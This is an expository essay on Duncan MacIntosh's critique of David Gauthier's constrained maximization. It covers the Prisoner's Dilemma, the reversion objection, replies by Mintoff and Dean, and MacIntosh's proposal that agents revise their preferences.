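# Duncan MacIntosh's Critique of David Gauthier's Constrained Maximization

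## How did Gauthier try to show that keeping agreements is rational?

Constrained maximization is a theory of rational choice that the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier set out in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier wanted to derive morality from each person's pursuit of her own preferences, without assuming that she cares about anyone else. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) divides his argument into two parts. Gauthier first identifies morality with the rules that such people would accept if they bargained rationally from a fair starting point. He then tries to show that they have reason to keep the bargain even when breaking it would serve their preferences better.

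Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, disputed the second part in a series of papers from 1988 to 1991. He grants that a disposition to keep agreements can be worth acquiring but denies that this makes keeping them rational. He proposes that agents change their preferences instead.

In *Leviathan* (1651), a character Thomas Hobbes calls the Foole asks why he should perform his side of a covenant once the other party has already performed. Hobbes answered that known covenant-breakers find no allies, and that a sovereign will punish them. Gauthier found this unsatisfactory. Maintaining a sovereign takes resources, so people who could keep agreements without one would all be better off. And on Gauthier's view, someone who keeps her word only so that others will trust her later shows no constraint. Zenzinger, in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, reads these complaints as the key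 to Gauthier's project. On this reading, Gauthier wanted an agent who reasons differently from the Foole, while Hobbes's agent only looks further ahead. That meant revising the theory of rational choice itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes three main strategies for answering the Foole and reports that revising the theory of rational choice has been the least influential.

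### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Gauthier and his critics argue about the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, Ann and Bob, each choose once, and neither choice affects the other. Each can cooperate, which means keeping to an arrangement that benefits both, or defect, which means breaking it for private gain. In the usual story, they are prisoners who want as little jail time as possible. The payoffs below come from MacIntosh's *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1991). Ann's payoff is first in each pair, and players prefer outcomes with higher numbers.

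| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ann defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Bob defects, she gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. She gains one unit by defecting in either case, so she does not need to guess what Bob will do. Game theorists say that defecting *dominates* cooperating. Bob faces the same choice, so if both reason this way, both defect and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

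Only the order of the four payoffs matters to the argument, and Ann need not be selfish in the everyday sense. Mintoff points out that the conflict comes from two people valuing outcomes differently, which can happen even when they care about much more than their own survival or comfort. The argument does assume the standard view of rational choice, which is also Gauthier's starting point. On this view, a choice is rational if it is maximizing, meaning that it gives the agent the highest expected satisfaction of the preferences she has at the time.

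### The compliance problem

Ann and Bob could talk beforehand and agree to cooperate. The bargaining would be easy in this game, since only one outcome is sensible to agree on. But the agreement would not change the numbers in the table, so when the time came to act, each would still do better by defecting, whatever the other did. MacIntosh adds that if neither can rationally keep the agreement, neither can sincerely make it. The compliance problem is to explain why it is rational to keep an agreement that it was rational to make, when breaking it would now bring a better result.

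The difficulty remains even if one player can see what the other has done, so mistrust does not fully explain it. Suppose Bob moves first and Ann second. If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so she defects. Bob can predict this, so he expects 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. He therefore defects, and then Ann does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces this version to David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens second will not help first because he expects nothing in return, and both lose their harvests.

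The version with a second mover is the harder test for Gauthier because Ann cannot excuse defecting as self-defence. She has already had her benefit, the game is about to end, and she will never meet Bob again.

In MacIntosh's slightly richer sequence, Ann and Bob each show what they intend to do before anyone acts. Then Bob acts, and then Ann acts. He says it makes no difference whether Ann knows what Bob did. This sequence separates two questions that are easily confused. Is it rational for Ann to form the intention to cooperate, given that Bob will cooperate if he sees it? And is it rational for her to carry out that intention when her turn comes? Answering the first question might do nothing to solve the compliance problem.

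### What a constrained maximizer is

Gauthier approaches the compliance problem by asking what sort of agent it is best to be. A *straightforward maximizer* always makes the choice that maximizes their utility, and so keeps an agreement only when keeping it does so. A *constrained maximizer* is willing, under certain conditions, to keep an agreement even when breaking it would bring them more utility.

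Gauthier's definition of a constrained maximizer has two clauses. The first covers which joint arrangements she is prepared to join. If everyone followed the arrangement, she must do at least as well as she would if everyone went their own way, and she must come close to what a fair bargain would give her. (Gauthier's own bargaining rule, "minimax relative concession", roughly keeps the largest proportional sacrifice anyone makes as small as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it recommends that both cooperate.) The second clause covers when she does her part. She estimates how likely the others are to do theirs, uses that estimate to work out what she can expect from cooperating, and cooperates only if this is more than she would get if nobody cooperated.

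MacIntosh's payoffs illustrate the difference between the two kinds of agent. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will cooperate with probability *p*. If she cooperates, her expected payoff is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. As a constrained maximizer, she compares this with 2, the payoff when everyone defects, and cooperates if *p* is above one half. A straightforward maximizer with the same beliefs compares it with her expected payoff from defecting against Bob, which is 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. This is always 1 more than she expects from cooperating, so she never cooperates. The two agents have the same preferences over outcomes but compare cooperating with different benchmarks.

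On MacIntosh's account, a constrained maximizer cooperates with those who share her disposition and defects against everyone else, including people who would cooperate with her unconditionally. He thinks she may as well exploit them, since their cooperation does not depend on hers. Gauthier's wording seems to imply that she would cooperate with them. An unconditional cooperator is certain to cooperate, so Ann expects 3, which is more than 2, and under the second clause she should cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the same difference between computer programs that the philosopher Peter Danielson wrote to play the game. A program modelled on Gauthier's definition cooperates with unconditional cooperators and earns the reward for joint cooperation, while a rival program exploits them and earns more. The discrepancy does not affect what happens when two constrained maximizers meet,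 which is the case in dispute.

### Why the disposition pays

According to the dominance argument, Ann does better by defecting whatever Bob does. Gauthier argued that this does not show she does better by being disposed to defect. That would follow only if the chance of Bob's cooperating did not depend on Ann's disposition. But if Bob is a constrained maximizer, he considers what Ann is like before he decides, and he cooperates only if he expects her to do so. If Ann is a straightforward maximizer, she loses the chance of his cooperation.

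This reply relies on transparency, the assumption that each agent can see the other's disposition before choosing. Given transparency, two constrained maximizers recognize each other, both cooperate, and each gets 3. In any other pairing of the two types both players defect and each gets 2. The choice between dispositions then looks like this:

| | Bob is constrained | Bob is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
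| **Ann is constrained** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Ann is straightforward** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Ann never does worse by being constrained, and she does better whenever she meets another constrained maximizer. If a fraction *q* of the people she might meet are constrained, her expected payoff is 2 + *q* with the disposition and 2 without it. If they are all straightforward maximizers, she gains nothing from the disposition, but she also loses nothing, because nobody can take advantage of it.

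The players can see each other's basis for choosing, but their choices remain independent. MacIntosh (1991) is careful about this in *Preference's Progress*, because if Bob's cooperating depended on Ann's actually cooperating, then cooperating would be the maximizing act for her and there would be no puzzle.

Real people are harder to read than this. Gauthier agreed, and argued separately that the disposition still benefits its holders when people are only "translucent", meaning that others can often but not always tell which disposition someone has. Some critics doubt that we can spot constrained maximizers even that well. MacIntosh grants Gauthier full transparency, so his objections would stand even if nobody could deceive anybody.

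### The step from disposition to action

Suppose all of this is right, and it is rational for Ann to become a constrained maximizer. Return to the game in which she moves second. Bob has seen her disposition and has cooperated. She can now have 3 by cooperating or 4 by defecting. Gauthier does not dispute those numbers, and he does not say that cooperating is secretly the maximizing act. He says that it is rational anyway. MacIntosh sets out the reasoning in three steps:

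1. It is maximizing, and therefore rational, to acquire the disposition to cooperate with those who share it.
2. It is rational to act on a disposition that it is rational to have.
3. So it is rational to cooperate.

The whole dispute is about step 2, which MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, calls the Inheritance Principle. He takes the label from Mark Vorobej, who took it from Derek Parfit. On this principle, an action inherits its rationality from the disposition behind it. On the standard theory, Ann's action is rational only if it is itself maximizing, and cooperating is not. Gauthier instead applies the test of maximization to the disposition, and counts an action as rational if the right disposition dictates it.

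Gauthier and the standard theorist agree that nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, so the intention and the act must be either both rational or both irrational. The standard theorist evaluates the act first. Cooperating is not maximizing, so it is irrational, and intending to cooperate must be irrational too. Gauthier starts with the intention, which he considers rational because intending to cooperate is maximizing, and concludes that cooperating must also be rational. Their shared premise cannot settle whether the act or the intention should be evaluated first.

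Gauthier needs step 2. Without it, he would have shown only that a rational person has reason to become someone who will cooperate. That result is useful, but the Foole could accept it and still ask his original question, which was whether he has a reason to perform now that the other party has performed and he is free to do as he likes.

### Campbell's stability requirement

Richmond Campbell, who presented his argument in a talk at Dalhousie in 1986 and published it as *Moral Justification and Freedom* (1988), saw that the disposition can secure cooperation only if the agent cannot drop it at will. Suppose Bob can see Ann's disposition, but Ann can drop it whenever she wants. She acquires it, Bob notices, and Bob cooperates. Ann's preferences have not changed, and she still ranks the outcome worth 4 above the outcome worth 3, so she drops the disposition and defects, leaving Bob with 1.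 Bob can foresee this, so he defects from the start and both are back at 2.

The disposition therefore has to be stable. It also has to determine what Ann does, since a disposition that she kept but could act against would reassure Bob no better than an unstable one. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, reports that Campbell thinks of the disposition as a kind of reflex. On this view, Ann cooperates because her disposition compels her to, and she would otherwise follow the dominance argument and defect.

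In Gauthier's defence, Campbell argued that the standard of maximization should apply to dispositions before particular choices. If it is applied to choices first, the agent ends up as a straightforward maximizer, who does worse by that standard. He thought the standard at least supports itself when it is applied to dispositions first.

Gauthier never explicitly argues that a rational agent should give up the power to change her disposition, so Zenzinger builds an argument for him. If it is rational to choose a disposition, it is rational to do whatever is necessary to put it into effect. Since the benefits of constrained maximization come only to those who cannot back out, it is rational to give up the ability to back out. This is a fair argument for Ann's giving up that ability. MacIntosh took up the separate question of whether she acts rationally once she has done so.

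He answered Campbell in "Libertarian Agency and Rational Morality" (1988), which argues that an agent whose disposition forces her to cooperate is not acting at all, let alone rationally. *Two Gauthiers?* (1989) finds two incompatible accounts of the disposition in *Morals by Agreement*, one treating it as a permanent mechanism and the other as a changed set of preferences, and recommends the second. *Preference's Progress* (1991) develops that account into a full theory and defends it against objections. *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1991) states the theory more briefly and also criticizes a proposal by the economist Amartya Sen. *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) extends the argument to nuclear deterrence, where a state may do best to intend to retaliate even though actually retaliating would do no good.

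## Why does MacIntosh say that a constraining disposition cannot make cooperation rational?

MacIntosh argues that Gauthier's case fails whether or not Ann can drop her disposition once Bob has seen it and cooperated. If she cannot drop it, it forces her to cooperate, and forced behaviour is neither free nor rational. If she can, she now has as good a reason to drop it as she once had to acquire it. Zenzinger presents these objections as a dilemma, though he says MacIntosh does not put them that way. Both objections depend on Ann's preferences staying the same, so that she still ranks 4 above 3.

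### A disposition that Ann cannot drop

In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh compares a permanent disposition to a hypnotic compulsion or a deadman switch. If Gauthier's disposition is read as a mechanism of this kind, it makes Ann cooperate whatever she prefers at the time, which is why "Libertarian Agency" denies that she is acting at all. Zenzinger quotes MacIntosh as saying that people with such dispositions "have not chosen to co-operate, and so do not act rationally".

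This depends on a view about what makes behaviour an action. A sneeze, for example, has a cause but is not done for a reason. In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh holds that someone acts for a reason only if she wants to do the thing for its own sake or thinks it will get her something she wants. Neither is true of Ann, who does not value cooperating for itself and gets 3 from it when she could have 4. MacIntosh accepts that automatic behaviour can be rational. He counts the moves basketball players make by trained reflex as rational because the reflexes help them win, whereas Ann's disposition stopped helping her when Bob made his choice.

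Gauthier cannot give up the claim that cooperation is voluntary, since he describes the result of his argument as "voluntary compliance". He also starts from the standard definition of rational choice and admits that cooperating is not the maximizing act, so MacIntosh concludes that cooperating is irrational by Gauthier's own definition. MacIntosh also thinks that when Gauthier says the disposition "explains" cooperative choices, he suggests that it causes them without justifying them. This is weak evidence, because people often explain what someone did by citing her good reasons for doing it.

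Zenzinger replies on Gauthier's behalf that Ann chose the disposition freely, so whatever she does because of it is also free. MacIntosh accepts that acquiring the disposition may have been rational, but thinks that in doing so Ann rationally arranged to behave irrationally. Someone who locks herself in a room and throws the key out of the window may have had an excellent reason to do it, but she does not go on choosing to stay.

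Joe Mintoff, who disagrees with MacIntosh about much else, supports him here. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff (2002) discusses Howard Sobel's suggestion that a person might make an act inevitable by sheer force of will. Sobel compares this to a person handcuffing herself to the stove so that she cannot answer the door. The act would then be trivially rational, as her only option. Mintoff replies that being handcuffed is not a way of intending to stay put, since she may be struggling to get free and cannot reconsider. Her staying put is not an action, so it is neither rational nor irrational.

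Permanence also has a disadvantage because, as Zenzinger points out, an agent who cannot change her disposition cannot respond if circumstances change. In Ann's game the disposition is worth one unit, the difference between 3 and 2. If losing that flexibility would reduce her payoff by a unit or more, she has no reason to acquire the disposition.

### A disposition that Ann can drop

Suppose instead that Ann can revise her disposition at any time, and ask at two different moments which one serves her better.

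| When Ann asks | Payoff if constrained | Payoff if straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Before Bob chooses | 3 | 2 |
| After Bob has cooperated | 3 | 4 |

Before Bob chooses, Ann's constrained disposition gets him to cooperate. Once he has chosen to cooperate, its only remaining effect is to make her settle for 3, so the disposition that maximizes is now the disposition to defect. The reversion objection is that if it is rational to have whichever disposition maximizes, and rational to act on it, Ann should switch dispositions and defect.

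Ann gains a unit by dropping the disposition whether Bob has cooperated or secretly defected, so it does not matter whether she can see what he did. If he has defected, keeping it gives her 1 and dropping it gives her 2. She also does not need to have learned anything unexpected. MacIntosh stresses that both players knew from the start what the disposition would do at each stage. The difference now is that some of its effects are already in the past.

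Campbell had already seen that Ann would be tempted to drop a disposition she was free to drop. MacIntosh's point is more damaging to Gauthier because MacIntosh grants the Inheritance Principle, that it is rational to act on a rational disposition, and still concludes that Ann should defect. Bob can foresee this, so he defects too.

Two other philosophers made much the same objection. Mark Vorobej had argued in 1986 that if a state does best before a nuclear attack to be disposed to retaliate, it does best after the attack to be disposed not to. In 1988 the rational choice theorist Edward McClennen wrote, in the passage that Zenzinger quotes, that expected utility favours the constrained policy when the agent is choosing a policy, but favours acting as a straightforward maximizer when the agent is choosing an action. McClennen offered his own revision of Gauthier's argument instead of concluding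 that cooperation is hopeless. MacIntosh describes *Preference's Progress* as partly an elaboration and defence of that revision.

Zenzinger considers whether Ann could choose the constrained disposition again each time the question comes up, and replies that Bob would have no guarantee that she would, since her past dispositions are no sure guide to her future ones. A stronger objection is that when the question comes up after Bob's move, Ann gets a payoff of 3 if she renews the disposition and 4 if she lets it lapse.

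MacIntosh tries to extend the reversion objection to permanent dispositions. He calls Gauthier's principle incoherent because it first requires Ann to acquire a disposition that she cannot revoke and later requires her to revoke it. He admits that it is a good question how rationality could oblige anyone to do the impossible, but answers that Gauthier's principle, as stated, does require this. Gauthier could easily restate the principle so that it compares only the dispositions an agent can have at the time. Ann would then have just one, so she would have nothing to revert to. Against a permanent disposition, MacIntosh therefore has to rely on his claim that forced cooperation is not a rational action.

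### Four versions of Gauthier's principle

Gauthier might say that MacIntosh has misread his principle, so MacIntosh tries four versions of it. He labels them (b) to (e), since (a) is his label for the standard theory.

On version (b), a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition that it is maximizing to adopt. This is the version the table refutes, because when Ann's turn comes, it is maximizing to adopt the disposition to defect.

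According to version (c), a choice is rational if it agrees with the disposition that it *was* maximizing to adopt for that choice. It was maximizing for Ann to commit herself to cooperating, so she should now cooperate. MacIntosh replies that she can make a second commitment after Bob has chosen and before she acts, and the maximizing one to make then is to defect. Both commitments come before her choice and are about it, so version (c) supports both cooperating and defecting. If only one commitment can determine what is rational, he thinks it should be the later one, since it takes account of her present situation.

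MacIntosh concedes that if the principle picked out only the irrevocable disposition that Ann adopted before Bob chose, cooperating might be a free and rational choice, because Gauthier would simply have redefined what such a choice is. Gauthier had written something close to this in 1984. Superson (2005), in *The Rationality of Dispositions and the Rationality of Actions*, quotes him as holding that a rational intention remains rational to carry out when the circumstances it was meant for arrive, provided that nothing relevant has changed except what had to change. Bob's cooperation is a change that had to happen, so it does not justify Ann in abandoning her intention. But under the quoted principle she could still form a new intention to defect, which would also be maximizing at that point. Gauthier would need to add that a standing intention rules out new ones that conflict with it.

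Gauthier argued against reconsidering the earlier decision. He thought that an agent who weighs the disadvantages of acting on her disposition when she adopts it, and again when the time comes to act, counts them twice. MacIntosh answers in *Retaliation Rationalized* that the two calculations are different. A state that threatens retaliation weighs the hope of preventing an attack against the harm of carrying out the threat. Once an attack has come, only the harm remains. Ann's case is similar, although her disposition has succeeded where the threat failed. At her turn, it can bring her no further benefit, and she will still lose a unit by acting on it.

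Under version (d), a choice is rational if it expresses the disposition that it is maximizing to have overall, across the whole sequence of choices. The best plan Ann can carry through is to become constrained and then cooperate, since Bob would detect a plan to defect. MacIntosh replies that "overall" has to mean "from now on". Once Bob has chosen, Ann gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and a rational agent responds to changes in her circumstances. Someone who thinks the whole plan is the right thing to assess will reject this reply even if they agree with all of MacIntosh's numbers, because they would compare the payoffs of whole plans instead.

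According to version (e), a choice is rational if a commitment requires it and making that commitment was both maximizing and a condition of enjoying an earlier advantage. Bob cooperated only because Ann had committed herself, so on this version she should honour the commitment. MacIntosh says that after Bob's choice Ann can gain a new advantage, the assurance of the payoff from defecting, and that committing herself to defect is a condition of having it. So version (e) requires defection too.

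This is MacIntosh's least convincing reply. Ann's commitment produced the benefit of Bob's cooperation, but she could get the payoff from defecting without any prior commitment, since it is just the payoff of the act she is considering. Gauthier could limit version (e) to benefits that come from other people's responses. He would then have to explain why an agent who cares only about satisfying her own preferences should reciprocate a benefit she already has, which is hard to do from his starting assumptions.

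MacIntosh also considers whether Gauthier could recommend becoming the kind of person who keeps her old dispositions, but he thinks the same problem returns. Ann benefits from being that kind of person only until Bob chooses. After that, she would do better to be someone who reconsiders dispositions that have stopped being useful.

### Does MacIntosh assume what he needs to prove?

Gauthier's defenders can complain that MacIntosh assumes the theory Gauthier rejects, since constrained cooperation looks irrational to someone who already thinks that every rational choice maximizes. Christopher Morris, a philosopher who refereed *Preference's Progress*, made this complaint precise by asking why the aim of rationality must be "structurally identical to the decision rule it is rational to follow". The aim and the rule differ in some familiar cases. For example, someone who wants to fall asleep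 usually does worse by trying to sleep at every moment. Gauthier keeps the aim of maximizing and changes only the rule.

MacIntosh replies that his criticism is internal to Gauthier's theory. He grants, for the sake of argument, that choosing by a rule is rational if having that rule maximizes, so he is not arguing that cooperating is irrational because it fails to maximize. But by the time Ann has to choose, he points out, having the constrained rule no longer maximizes, so the rule fails Gauthier's own test.

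This defence of the reversion objection is fair but incomplete. MacIntosh applies the test again at Ann's turn, but Gauthier describes a person who chooses "on utility maximizing grounds, not to make further choices on those grounds", and so has stopped applying the test. MacIntosh can reply that Gauthier defines rationality in terms of *present* preferences, which seems to support a fresh assessment at each moment. But that definition specifies only what Ann is trying to satisfy, not how often she should reassess her rule for satisfying it.

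MacIntosh gives a further reason for applying the test to actions when he answers Campbell in *Two Gauthiers?*. Campbell had complained that applying maximization to actions first leaves us with a disposition that fails to maximize. MacIntosh replies that applying it to dispositions first leaves us with actions that fail to maximize. Neither order gives us both a disposition and actions that maximize, so Campbell's complaint is no reason to prefer Gauthier's order.

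The charge of begging the question is a stronger objection to the argument about forced behaviour. In that argument, MacIntosh relies on a general claim that only maximizing can turn an agent's preferences into a conclusive reason for action. Gauthier denies this, and nothing in his theory commits him to it. MacIntosh can still say that a person under hypnotic compulsion does not act freely, which hardly anyone would dispute. He needs the general claim only if Ann could defect but decides to keep her commitment.

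### Mintoff: a free agent can stand by her intention

Mintoff (2000) uses that possibility to reply directly to MacIntosh. *Is Rational and Voluntary Constraint Possible?* argues that constraint can be both rational and voluntary, given an account of rational intention that had been gaining support for independent reasons. Mintoff's 2002 paper describes the kind of account he favours, using the work of the philosopher of action Michael Bratman. On Bratman's view, an intention controls what the agent does, shapes her further plans, and tends to persist unless she gets relevant new information. A resolute agent can therefore change her mind, but she does not reconsider without a reason.

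Mintoff gives the example of someone who accepts thirty dollars in advance to mow a lawn while the owner, who is not a friend and whom he may never meet again, is away. Once he has the money, he would rather not do the work. If he mows the lawn anyway because he agreed to, Mintoff thinks we would not normally call him irrational. Mintoff also quotes Gauthier's later proposal, from 1994, that it is rational to keep a commitment as long as keeping it leaves you better off than if you had never made it. By this test, Ann compares the 3 she gets by cooperating with the 2 she would have had without any commitment, and ignores the 4 she could get by defecting.

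This answers the claim that constraint has to be involuntary, because Ann can defect at any time and chooses not to. It also answers the reversion objection if Ann needs new information to have a reason to reconsider, since Bob did exactly what she expected. But if it is enough that her intention can no longer benefit her, she has a reason to reconsider as soon as Bob has moved. MacIntosh already accepted that no new facts emerge, and based his objection on the change in consequences. Bratman's remark that intentions tend to persist does not show which standard for reconsidering is correct.

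Mintoff also needs intentions to supply reasons of their own. MacIntosh denies that they do, because he thinks an intention is either what an agent forms when she thinks she already has a conclusive reason, or just a combination of beliefs and desires. Mintoff uses Bratman's example of a driver who arbitrarily chooses between two equally good highways. Her decision seems to give her a reason to turn right at the junction, though before it she had no more reason to turn right than left. But the decision only breaks a tie. It does not show that an intention can outweigh a preference, and Ann's intention would have to outweigh her preference for 4 over 3.

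Mintoff seems to have recognized this difficulty, because he raises the reversion objection himself in discussing a harder case, Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. In the puzzle, you receive a million dollars tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. Mintoff says it seems that a rational agent could not form this intention while remaining free to revoke it, because she ought to revoke it after collecting the money. The person mowing the lawn has also been paid before he has to do anything unpleasant, so Mintoff needs to explain why that person should keep his intention after being paid when the toxin drinker should not.

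### Dean: judge the policy, not the moment of adopting it

Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, restates Gauthier's argument in terms of policies. MacIntosh, who refereed the paper, raised a version of the reversion objection. Dean separates the aim of a theory of rationality from the policy it recommends. He also separates a policy that it is rational to *choose* from a *rational policy*, one that itself best satisfies the aim. He thinks Gauthier should not rest his case on the claim that constrained maximization is a rationally chosen disposition, so his own argument does not need actions to inherit their rationality from an earlier act of adoption.

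Dean replies to the reversion objection that some changes in the world can make a policy wrong. If people became much harder to read, for example, straightforward maximization might become the right policy. But he thinks it perverse to say that the best policy for a certain situation becomes wrong merely because that situation arises.

MacIntosh could describe the situation more narrowly, as "Bob has already cooperated and it is my turn". The best policy then seems to be to defect and collect 4. Dean's discussion of transparency suggests an answer. He observes that a person can exploit a partner only if the partner has misjudged her policy. If Bob can read Ann perfectly, a policy of defecting after he cooperates never earns her 4, because Bob will not cooperate with someone who has that policy.

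Dean's reply meets the reversion objection more fully than Mintoff's. Mintoff has to show that Ann's intention survives a moment when she would do better to drop it. Dean denies that this moment is the right time to test her policy, and he can point out that under transparency constrained agents do better than straightforward ones by the standard both accept. But he still has to show that the best policy determines what is rational on a particular occasion. Ann has reached her turn because Bob read her correctly. She can have 4, which she wants more than 3, and nothing she does now can affect how Bob treated her. Dean can tell her that cooperating belongs to the policy that serves her best, but he cannot point to anything she wants that cooperating will get her. MacIntosh thinks she will have a reason to cooperate only if what she wants has changed.

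## Which preferences does MacIntosh say an agent should adopt instead?

In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh argues that Gauthier partly saw the solution himself. *Morals by Agreement* supports a preference reading as well as the mechanism reading, which treats the constrained disposition as a permanent device. On the preference reading, Ann has changed what she wants. She now values cooperating for its own sake with people who share her preference, and she values it more than what she would gain by defecting.

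### Two readings of *Morals by Agreement*

MacIntosh supports the mechanism reading by citing Gauthier's remark that "duty over-rides advantage". Gauthier also warns that a constrained maximizer "may find herself required to act" in a way that leaves her worse off than if she had never entered into cooperation. He writes that "constrained maximization is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise". That last claim would be false if Ann wanted to cooperate more than she wanted the extra unit, because cooperating would then be straightforward maximization.

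Other passages point towards the preference reading. Gauthier describes the just person as someone who "has internalized the idea of mutual benefit". He says an honest person does not cheat when she has the chance, because "she rightly judges such conduct irrational". Late in the book, he describes people who "come to value the morality" they first saw only as a rational constraint.

These passages are weaker evidence than MacIntosh suggests. Gauthier can call cheating irrational because it violates a rational disposition, even if the honest person still wants the gains. In the passage about coming to value morality, people first accept the constraint as rational and later grow attached to it. MacIntosh acknowledges this order in *Preference's Progress*. He says that for Gauthier the new preference only reinforces conduct that was already rational, whereas on MacIntosh's own view the conduct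 is not rational until the preference has changed.

Gauthier also rejected the preference reading. MacIntosh notes that Gauthier defended the dispositional view in print and recommended it in correspondence. In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, MacIntosh (1992) adds that Gauthier, in a 1988 reply to his critics, insisted that his proposal differed from preference revision and could stand on its own. The preference reading is therefore better understood as a repair to Gauthier's theory than as an account of what he meant.

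The repair makes cooperation voluntary. If Ann wants most of all to cooperate with Bob, she does so freely, and the standard theory of rational choice already counts her choice as rational. But she is no longer constrained, since she is doing what she most wants to do. MacIntosh thinks Gauthier has to give up one or the other. When Ann acts, either her behaviour expresses her preferences at that time, in which case nothing is constraining her, or it does not, in which case she is not acting voluntarily. (Mintoff's resolute agent, who keeps an intention she is free to drop, is an attempt to find a third possibility.)

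Danielson asked whether the two readings differ. A preference also causes behaviour, so why should acting from a preference be free if acting from a mechanism is not? MacIntosh replies that whether Ann acts freely depends on whether what moves her fits the balance of everything she wants, whatever we call it. If she acquired an isolated urge to cooperate while still wanting the extra unit more, acting on it would go against that balance, so she has to change how she ranks the outcomes.

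### When is it rational to change preferences?

In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh proposes his own principle of rational choice, which he labels (f). Under (f), a choice is rational if it maximizes on the rational preferences the agent has when she chooses. Her preferences are rational if having other preferences would not satisfy them better. So if Ann now has the set of preferences *P*, it is rational for her to keep *P* unless having some other set, *P\**, would better satisfy *P*.

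Most preferences pass this test, because wanting something usually leads a person to pursue it. Ann's preferences in the Prisoner's Dilemma fail it when Bob can see them. If she keeps them, Bob defects and she gets 2, but she gets 3 if she replaces them with preferences that lead him to cooperate. Both numbers measure how well she does by her original preferences, so those preferences give her a reason to replace them.

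After the change, Ann acts on her new preferences. The reversion objection does not apply, because she no longer wants 4 more than 3 once Bob has chosen. According to MacIntosh, she acquires the new preference as a means of getting Bob to cooperate, but it is a preference for cooperating with people like Bob for its own sake. If she wanted to cooperate only as a means, her desire would lapse as soon as it had got Bob to cooperate.

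MacIntosh treats this as a two-step game. First, Ann and Bob each choose a set of preferences, which the other can see. Then each chooses whether to cooperate or defect, possibly in secret. They judge the first choice by their original preferences and the second by their new ones.

Ann would ideally adopt preferences that led Bob to cooperate while letting her defect. But Bob can see what she has chosen, and he will not adopt preferences that would have him cooperate with someone who is going to exploit him. The best she can do is adopt preferences on which she cooperates exactly when that is needed to get the other person's cooperation, and defects otherwise. A preference ordering that does this is difficult to write down.

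### Why Sen's orderings fail

In 1974, Amartya Sen described two orderings that a moral person might have in place of the usual one.

| Ann's ordering | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Only Ann defects | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only Ann cooperates |
| Assurance Game | Both cooperate | Only Ann defects | Both defect | Only Ann cooperates |
| Other-regarding | Both cooperate | Only Ann cooperates | Only Ann defects | Both defect |

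An obvious candidate is the preference ordering of the Assurance Game, which differs from that of the Prisoner's Dilemma only in ranking joint cooperation first. Sen thought that two people with this ordering would cooperate if each felt assured that the other would, and that knowing each other's preferences would assure them. MacIntosh agrees that they will cooperate if their actions are public. Once Bob has cooperated, Ann gets her favourite outcome by cooperating too, and Bob knows this.

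If they act in secret, however, the ordering does not determine what they should do. MacIntosh gives the four outcomes utilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10, from best to worst. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will cooperate with probability *p*. Her expected utility from cooperating is 40*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 30*p*. Her expected utility from defecting is 30*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 20 + 10*p*. Both equal 25 when *p* is one half, so Ann should cooperate if *p* is higher and defect if it is lower. But Bob is in the same position, so she cannot work out *p* from his preferences.

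The tie at one half comes from the particular numbers. If joint cooperation were worth 100 to Ann instead of 40, she would cooperate whenever *p* was above one eighth. But whatever the numbers, she will defect when *p* is low enough, because she would rather defect than cooperate alone. Two such agents will both cooperate if they expect cooperation and both defect if they expect defection, and their preferences and rationality don't determine which they should expect.

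MacIntosh's second objection, in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, is that an agent with Assurance Game preferences cooperates with people who cooperate unconditionally, even though exploiting them would better satisfy her original preferences.

With other-regarding preferences, Ann cooperates whatever Bob does, which removes the uncertainty but leaves her open to exploitation. If Bob has kept his original preferences, he defects and she gets 1, measured by her original preferences. If Bob has become other-regarding too, she would have done better to keep her original preferences and get 4. So she has no reason to change. MacIntosh also considers letting her add the other-regarding preferences to her original ones, but then she would rank joint cooperation both above and below defecting alone, and could not act consistently.

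### The five-rank ordering

MacIntosh therefore proposes an ordering that takes account of what kind of person Ann is dealing with. From most to least preferred, she should want to:

1. defect against (i) anyone who she knows did, will or likely will defect, (ii) anyone unconditionally disposed to cooperate, and (iii) anyone unconditionally disposed to defect;
2. have both players cooperate;
3. cooperate with those who are disposed to choose as if their own first two preferences were ranks 1 and 2, and who do not fit (i);
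4. defect while the other cooperates, when the other is someone described in rank 3;
5. cooperate while the other defects.

Roughly, Ann still wants as little jail time as possible, but she wants even more to cooperate with people who have preferences like hers.

Suppose Ann and Bob both hold this ordering and choose in secret. Ann sees that Bob is not unconditionally disposed to do anything, and she has no reason to think he will defect, so she cannot satisfy rank 1 by defecting against him. Defecting would get her rank 4 at best, while cooperating satisfies rank 3 and probably rank 2 as well, since Bob has the same reasons to cooperate. So both cooperate, and each gets 3 by their original preferences.

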